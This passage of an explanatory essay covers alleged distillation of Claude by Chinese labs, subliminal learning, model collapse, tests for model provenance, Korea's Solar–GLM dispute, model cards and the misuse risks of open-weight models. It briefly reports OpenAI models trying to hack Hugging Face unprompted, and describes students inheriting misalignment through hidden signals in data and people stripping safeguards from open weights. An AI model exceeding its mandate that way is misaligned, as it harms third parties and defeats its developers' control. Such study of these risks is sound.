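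In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts (ChinaTechNews, *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) later gave much larger figures. The last column below divides each total by the length of the period.

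| Company | Exchanges attributed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals are misleading because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half as high.

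In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) referred back to these allegations and reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by about 90 to 99%.

The accused companies have mostly said little. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out, and Alibaba did not immediately answer the September claims, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The fullest reply came from China's commerce ministry, in response to a similar accusation by US agencies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called the accusation groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too.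 Tian Feng told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that the June allegation was an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic's September report also names.

In July Michael Kratsios, a White House official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, answered that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

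The argument behind the joke is weak, because Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on 9 June and a developer can add distilled data in post-training without repeating months of pretraining. Kratsios's claim is weak too. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence for it, and the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Chinese companies in September targeted its Opus models rather than Fable 5.

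### What the evidence can show

Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is well placed to know that somebody used thousands of fake accounts to send repetitive requests. It linked the accounts to particular companies through network addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other firms. In February it said that Moonshot's request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the accused companies and argues for tighter controls on chip exports to China. OpenAI has made similar complaints, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded OpenAI's access limits, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. But OpenAI has the same interests as Anthropic, so its complaints are only partly independent support.

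Even perfect logs of what left Anthropic's servers would not be enough to establish what went into another company's model. According to Anthropic, some of the exchanges had other uses. Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's, saving at least some of them. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems, which could improve a Qwen model without any of Claude's words entering the training data.

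The counts also don't measure how much a student model improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure and points out that a teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be 46 billion, or about 0.3% of the 15.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain K2. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but it would be a very large collection for post-training, where K3 could plausibly have gained something.

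Anthropic's research on distillation found that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges collected from Claude contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning carries over to them. Claude's safeguards do not transfer with the abilities. That seems plausible, since someone collecting answers to coding tasks will see few refusals, and the filters Anthropic runs around Claude are not part of the collected text.

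### Subliminal learning

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can find in the text it is trained on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model (GPT-4.1 nano) that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect.

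The researchers repeated this with a teacher they had made broadly malicious by training it on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. For example, data from GPT-4.1 nano did not influence a Qwen model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, and OpenAI told the researchers that both had started from the same initial weights.

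A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let both models begin at weights θ₀, and let the teacher's extra training move it by a small step Δ. Its outputs on any input then change by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of how much each output responds to each weight. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one small step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's outputs moves by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

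Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from other weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. The same pattern appeared in small image classifiers. A student that imitated its teacher's irrelevant outputs on images of random noise learned to recognise more than half of handwritten digits, but only if it started from the teacher's initial weights.

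This result is a problem for derived models because many companies build on the same few open-weight models. If one company trains its version on the outputs of another's, that version may acquire traits that no inspection of the data would reveal. A model trained from scratch should be largely immune to hidden traits from other companies' models, though it can still learn a style, an opinion or a mistake that appears openly in the text. It has no such protection from models that share its own base, so a developer that pretrains one base and then trains later versions on the outputs of earlier ones recreates the conditions of the experiment in-house.

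Later work suggests that the effect is real but fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have produced different output. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which leaves the base weights frozen. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If its explanation is right, the risk is lower for companies that update every weight, as Cursor did for Composer 2. But LoRA cannot be the whole explanation, because the calculation above does not assume low-rank updates and the image classifiers were trained without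 them.

### Does training on model output ruin later models?

Errors might build up if each generation of models learns from the previous one's text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small version of Meta's OPT on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, fine-tuned the next copy on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In this process, which the researchers called model collapse, rare material disappears first, and the outputs eventually become narrow and wrong.

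The cause is easiest to see with a bell curve. Suppose we draw n samples from the curve, estimate its variance from them, draw n new samples from the estimated curve, and repeat. The usual variance estimate, which divides by n, multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n each time. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original variance is left on average after 100 generations. Each finite sample misses some of the rare values, and the process cannot recover them.

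The experiment depends on throwing the old data away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the damage was minor. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) took this further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by keeping all the earlier data and adding each generation's output to it. For a simple linear model they could calculate the result exactly. If new data replaces old, the error after k generations is k times the error of the first. If the data accumulates, it is

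1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

times the first error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations the error is 10 times as large with replacement and 1.55 times as large with accumulation. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly, getting steadily worse with replacement but not with accumulation.

In practice, developers come much closer to adding synthetic data to their existing data than to replacing it. They also filter it. Keeping only the programs that pass their tests, for example, adds information that the model's raw output didn't contain. The severe collapse seen when models are trained repeatedly on their own output is therefore unlikely, but a milder form is harder to rule out. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed in a simplified setting that even 1% of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving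 as its dataset grows. Common Crawl still offers its archives from before ChatGPT, so a developer starting now can mix in plenty of text written by people, but there is no equally clean supply of text about anything that has happened since 2022.

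## How can outsiders find out what a model was built from?

A name in Cursor's network traffic revealed the base model of Composer 2, but investigators can't count on such slips. Their other options depend on how much access they have to the model.

Outsiders who have a copy of the weights can compare the model's architecture, tokenizer and weight values with those of other models. Architecture is weak evidence because developers publish their designs and others reuse them. Moonshot based K2's architecture on DeepSeek-V3's but trained K2 from random weights. A developer can also adopt another model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, without taking any weights. Those who can only query the model can compare its answers with those of other models, or look for a signal that the original developer planted. Those who can do neither rely on documents and leaks.

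### Testing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for people who have the weights of two models. The null hypothesis is that the models started from independent random weights. Models that did so count as independent even if their developers used the same data or one developer distilled the other's model.

The test relies on a symmetry in how language models are built. Each block of a model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. Reordering the units, along with their connections, does not change the model's output, so a unit's position is arbitrary and set by the random initial weights. Further training changes a unit's weights but not its position. If each unit in one model most resembles the unit in the same position in another, the two models almost certainly started from the same initial weights.

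For two models with the same architecture, the test has four steps:

1. Take the same weight matrix from both models and measure how similar each row of one is to each row of the other.
2. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate how closely the pairing follows the original order, using the rank correlation r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [h(h² − 1)]. Here h is the number of hidden units and dᵢ is the distance between unit i's position and its partner's.
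4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that high if the null hypothesis is true, and combine the p-values from all the blocks.

The correlation r is 1 if every unit pairs with its counterpart, and should be close to 0 for unrelated models. Even a weak correlation is strong evidence that two models are related, because each block has so many units. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, which has 11,008 hidden units per block, an r of 0.1 in a single block would occur by chance less than once in 10²⁵ tries.

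Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. The p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁰ when Llama 2 was compared with four models derived from it, and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 when it was compared with four unrelated models. The investigator sets the false-positive rate by choosing the p-value threshold. A threshold of 1% wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, but the threshold can be far stricter because the p-values of related pairs are so small.

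Further training barely weakened the result. One of the derived models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Meta used to pretrain Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu, a leaked Mistral model with 70 billion weights, to Llama 2. To check for false positives, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts. The p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, so shared data alone did not produce a match.

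Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after training, so the researchers designed a second test. In many models each unit has a row in two different matrices, and a shuffle that preserves the model's output has to move both rows together. The second test pairs one model's rows with the other's, separately for each matrix, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, and it works on models of different sizes. They used it to trace which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it made the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. There is no proof that the test's p-values are exact, though they behaved as expected on 141 unrelated pairs. A positive result from either test doesn't show whether one model came from the other or both came from a third.

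### Testing with queries alone

Outsiders can't use these methods on a product like Composer 2, because Cursor hasn't released its weights. They can compare outputs instead, but raw similarity can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of the first LLaMA, which was trained independently, than to those of Code Llama, which was built from Llama 2.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, address part of this problem by adding a baseline. They send the same short prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, and record the first token of each reply. The prompts avoid phrases that every model would finish the same way. To conclude that the suspect was built from the possible parent, the test requires the suspect to agree with it significantly more often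 than with every control, with at most a 5% overall risk of a false alarm from chance.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 40% of prompts and with the closest control on 30%. With 1,000 prompts, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 700,000 tries. With 100 prompts, it would arise about 7% of the time, which is too often to reject the null hypothesis.

In trials on more than 600 public models, 90–95% of the model pairs that Nikolić and colleagues flagged were correct (precision), and they found 80–90% of the true pairs (recall). The 5% limit covers only chance in the choice of prompts, not cases where independent models agree because their developers used similar data. Most models in the trials were derived from others, so the share of false accusations would probably be higher in a group where few models were derived.

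The largest model tested had 4 billion weights. Heavy modification makes a model's origin harder to detect, and Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5 so extensively that a test like this might well have missed the connection. The researchers also assumed that nobody was altering a model's outputs to evade detection.

Two newer methods use more information about the original model. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that builds its prompts from the original's next-token scores and needs only text from the suspect model. Anyone can get those scores from an open-weight model, but this test too assumes that the suspect's developer doesn't know the prompts used. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the fact that models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on. If a suspect remembers text better the later it appeared in the original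 model's training, the suspect probably descends from that model. The test gives exact p-values, but only someone with the training data can run it, and it requires either a lot of the suspect's output or retraining several models.

A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by fine-tuning the model on a secret random string. To test a suspect model later, the developer enters the start of the string and checks whether the model completes it. This takes very few queries, but it doesn't help with models already released without a fingerprint, and further training may erase the fingerprint. Watermarks, which hide a statistical pattern in a model's text, are even less useful for open-weight models, because the software that picks each token usually adds them, and anyone who has the weights can run different software.

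### The dispute over Solar and GLM

South Korea's government is paying for a national AI model, partly to reduce its dependence on foreign ones. The science ministry required teams to design and pretrain their own models rather than fine-tune someone else's. KoreaTechDesk reports that the ministry looked for technical evidence such as random initial weights and a complete training record. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage, one of the five teams then competing, of breaking this rule. Ko claimed that Upstage had derived its model, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company now called Z.AI.

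The evidence was a similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' normalisation weights. These weights rescale the signals passing through each layer and keep training stable. Ko had measured cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The next day, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered in front of about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online, according to Digital Today. Kim showed training logs, checkpoints and a loss curve that started high and fell gradually, as expected when training starts from random weights. A model guessing evenly among Solar's 196,000 tokens has a loss of about 12.2, while an already trained model normally starts far lower.

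Kim also said that Solar's tokenizer shared only about 80,000 tokens with GLM's, or 41% of Solar's vocabulary, whereas related tokenizers generally share more than 70%. The overlap is 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, which is still below Kim's figure for related tokenizers. Ko's supporting evidence included similarities in code. Kim replied that Upstage had used openly licensed code for running the model and had since corrected the licence notice.

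One of Kim's arguments was poor. Kim said that because normalisation weights make up about 0.0004% of Solar, the other 99.9996% was completely different, but Ko had not compared those weights.

Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing the analysis before checking it further, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The company then published a revised analysis that largely refuted the original.

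### Why unrelated models can look alike

Normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay positive during training, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, a = (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and b = (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 4/4.16, or 0.96, even though knowing whether a number in a is high or low gives no clue about its counterpart in b. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before comparing them, is exactly 0.

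Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* applies both measures to four pairs of models. The models include INTELLECT-3, which another company fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE. Each figure is for the layer where that pair's cosine similarity was highest.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Known derivation | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
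| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | about 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | about 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |

Solar's cosine similarity to GLM was no higher than Phi's. Matching layers of Solar and GLM had an average similarity of 0.950, only slightly above the 0.940 for mismatched layers. If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, one would expect a clear gap between the two.

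Sionic AI still does not declare the models independent, because normalisation weights are too small a part of a model to settle the matter. That caution is reasonable, but there was no longer any good evidence of copying, and Upstage had produced fairly strong evidence against it. A developer could in principle fake its logs, but Upstage had trained Solar on chips that the government provided, so officials could presumably compare the logs with their own records. The weights of both models are public, so anyone can test the parts Ko left out.

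### Passing and failing the national test

Upstage passed the first evaluation on 15 January, while Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). NC AI missed the performance threshold. Naver met it but failed on independence because its model used Alibaba's weights in its vision encoder, the part that converts images into numbers. The Investor reports that the weights came from Qwen 2.5-VL 32B.

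The ministry objected to the encoder's weights. It accepted that developers commonly use open-source material but insisted that they train their own weights from scratch. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* quotes Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University, who thought this was the wrong test. Lee argued that if the aim is national control, the test should be whether Korea has the right and the ability to modify and run the model. This argument is strong for an open-weight component under a permissive licence, since Alibaba could not take the component back. But using it would not show that a Korean team could make the next one, which was also part of the programme's purpose.

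Upstage advanced again in August, alongside LG AI Research and SK Telecom (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

### Why data and distillation are harder to prove

A team that started from random weights and trained on text written by GLM might have met the requirement for fresh weights. Zhu and colleagues' tests would not have detected the use of GLM's text, since they classify distilled models, which are trained on another model's output, as independent. Copied weights leave thousands of units in matching positions, which has no plausible innocent explanation. Training on another model's text doesn't produce this pattern, because the positions of the new model's units depend on its own random start.

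The student's answers may well resemble the teacher's, but the resemblance could also come from text on the open web, as it could when a model calls itself ChatGPT. Even a model that recites a rare passage could have learned it from any of several copies. An investigator who has only the models' outputs can't prove distillation without knowing how similar the two models would have been otherwise, and nobody has a copy of the student trained without distillation to compare.

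Anthropic's traffic logs don't settle the question either, because they cover only activity on its own servers. A closed developer could watermark its outputs, and models trained on those outputs can learn to reproduce the watermark. But a study that Zhu and colleagues cite found that further fine-tuning removes it. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on what the model's developer discloses about data and distillation.

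### What model cards leave out

Developers usually disclose what a model was built from in its model card, the page that describes it on a site like Hugging Face. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They searched for safety-related words, acceptable-use policies and licences.

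| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

How much a model card said about safety depended on who made the model and hardly at all on how many people downloaded it. The word counts probably overstate how much the cards said about safety, because the search terms for chemical, biological and nuclear risks included any word beginning with "capabilit". Even general claims about a model's capabilities, promoted in a card, would have counted.

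Chae and colleagues also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models shaped their own through synthetic data, distillation or automated feedback. They call this the "hidden heritage problem". A company that builds on such a model can't tell, for example, whether the model's pattern of refusals came from its developer or from an earlier model. They give no count of how many model cards omit this information, so "rarely" is their judgement. The problem is worse when supply chains are long. Casper and colleagues note that many open-weight models are modified several times, often in different countries, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a harmful behaviour.

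The proposed remedy is a "safety card" with a section on ancestry. The developer would name the base model and exact checkpoint, say how many tokens of continued pretraining it added, and report any merging with other models or changes to the architecture. The developer would also list every model that influenced the new one without contributing weights. For each, the card would say whether the model wrote training examples, served as a teacher for distillation or scored answers, and estimate what share of the training data came from it. Anyone who modified the new model would have to update the card instead of copying the old one.

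A card like this would cover what tests have trouble detecting, so false entries would also be hard to catch. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have reasons to make themselves look good, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting sites. They also propose cryptographic signatures, which could show who wrote a card and whether anyone had changed it since, but not whether it was true. If weights were copied, investigators could at least test the declared base model against the published files.

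The proposal applies only to open-weight models, so it would not have required Cursor to fill in a card for Composer 2, a closed product built on an open model.

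## How much does publishing weights add to the risk of misuse?

Cursor can cut off any customer it catches misusing Composer 2, but Moonshot cannot cut off someone who has downloaded Kimi K2.5, the model Composer 2 is built on.

A developer that hosts its own model can screen requests and replies, look for patterns of abuse across accounts and suspend those responsible. It can also withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss, whose larger version had more than three million downloads a month.

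Open-weight developers keep a little influence through the companies that host their models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that hosts know which models they are running and could help developers monitor for abuse. But nobody can monitor a model that someone runs on their own computers.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training stays in the weights people download. But anyone with the weights and modest skills can remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered to disable safeguards. Once one person shares an altered model, others can download it without having to remove the safeguards themselves.

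### The marginal-risk framework

These differences show that open-weight models are harder to control, but not how much extra harm they cause. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the right quantity is marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models and existing tools such as web search. An open model that explains something already on Wikipedia adds very little. They propose six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse, and apply them to the automated discovery of software flaws:

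1. **Identify the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or states could use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had software that searches for flaws automatically. They need only one that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders run the same kind of software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and add layers of security so that one flaw is not enough to break in.
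4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated this work with an open model. A closed developer could monitor such requests but would struggle to tell attackers from security staff, who ask for the same things.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk.** They could use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems.
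6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their lead in tools and spend money on using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, where open models had already caused clear harm and good defences were hard to find. They also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. None of the six could establish on its own that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong.

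The framework is useful because it requires people to state what they are comparing. Its weakness is in the fourth step, because misuse of downloaded weights is hard to observe and a lack of evidence is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a hosted model. Kapoor and colleagues add that the framework covers only known risks and does not weigh them against the benefits of a release.

### When small increases add up

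A more basic objection is that total risk can become large even if no single release adds much. If R₀ is the risk at the start and mᵢ is the amount added by release i, the risk after n releases is

Rₙ = R₀ + m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ.

If developers approve any release that raises a model's success rate on a dangerous task by no more than three percentage points over the best model already available, ten successive releases could raise the rate from 20% to 50% without breaking the rule. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) themselves raise this problem in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

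Defenders of the framework can reply that it does not require comparing each release with the last one. Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones, so an assessor could compare every new model with the tools available in 2023. Defenders can also reply that withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one. That is true for each developer separately, but the total risk still rises if all of them reason this way. A better answer is to fix the baseline and add an absolute limit. OpenAI did part of this for gpt-oss when it asked whether the model would advance the frontier of open models and whether it could reach a fixed danger threshold.

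### Abuse imagery

The evidence of harm from open models is strongest for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that open models "remain the tool of choice" for offenders. Offenders can use these models offline, without moderation, and alter them to produce such images. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 altered models available for download on one dark-web forum.

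The rules offenders set on their forums are unusually direct evidence about marginal risk. The IWF found forums that advised against using cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might keep records and trace the user. Some forums banned members who tried to use them. Monitoring by closed developers seems to deter at least this group, and open models remove that deterrent.

The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as criminal in 2025. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443, and IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says new open video models may have contributed. The totals do not measure prevalence, because they also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. AI-generated images were about 1% of all the abuse images the charity acted on in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Pandey (2026),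 in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

Withholding the next image model would not undo this, because existing ones run on ordinary laptops. Kapoor and colleagues therefore favour action against models altered specifically for abuse and against the distribution of the images. But the sudden appearance of realistic video suggests that a new release can add much harm even when older models are already widely used.

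### Cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, there are good measurements of what open-weight models can do but much less evidence of what attackers have done with them. Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system (Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the method). In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model on this index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

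The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports a narrower gap than the six to ten months the institute had measured for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

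| Tester | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen benchmarks | 6–7 months |

The lag is shorter on short tasks, much as it is for general ability. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at building exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws.

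UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on simulated networks just before Moonshot published its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One of the networks has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to break into and steal from, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models (TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

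K3 was much weaker at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit in 41 tasks, while the leading American models produced 20. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was more reliable than earlier open-weight models but could not solve anything in the hardest set. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so a real attack on a well-run company would be harder.

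Documented attacks involve closed models too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts. Casper and colleagues cite research that found versions of open models altered specifically for malicious tasks, but no developer could see how people used them. Because developers of closed models can see and report misuse, counting known incidents will make closed models look worse, compared with open ones, than they are.

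In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face without being told to. The incident complicates the comparison further because it came from a closed developer's failure to control its own models, not from misuse by a customer. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

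Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Each seems right about a different kind of defender. A company with skilled engineers can inspect an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on private data without asking a supplier, while a hospital with two IT staff gains much less from access to the weights.

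### Biology

For biological weapons, the evidence comes almost entirely from tests, and the most thorough test of an open-weight model is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues asked how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger gpt-oss model with a computing budget of millions of dollars, though not enough to train such a model from scratch. Before the release, they trained one version to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible on biology with a web browser, and another version for hacking. They published neither version.

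Wallace and colleagues were concerned about the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. o3 is a closed OpenAI model below that threshold.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures; the expert benchmark on one test was 54%. The hacking version completed none of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that an internal safety group reviewed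 the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field.

The comparison with open-weight rivals probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same extra training. They may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because they used fairly little training data and simple tools. Most of the tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release, though it brought in outside testers and published enough for others to criticise the method.

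The result is also out of date as a guide to open-weight models in general. A month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. Open-weight models have since surpassed models of o3's generation. The gpt-oss study therefore supports the decision to release gpt-oss but provides very little evidence about K3.

Later public evaluations of Chinese models have not filled this gap. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. But the test did not measure whether the answers were correct. CAISI also did not remove the safeguards in GLM-5.2's weights, so its results show how easily someone could misuse the model with prompts alone. An attacker who altered the weights could presumably get more.

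Even correct answers may not be enough to make a weapon. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information they would need, and suggest that the later laboratory work is harder. Those studies used models that are now very old, and it is uncertain whether current open-weight models give novices real help. The possible harm is large enough that this uncertainty is a reason for caution.

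### Who can run the largest models?

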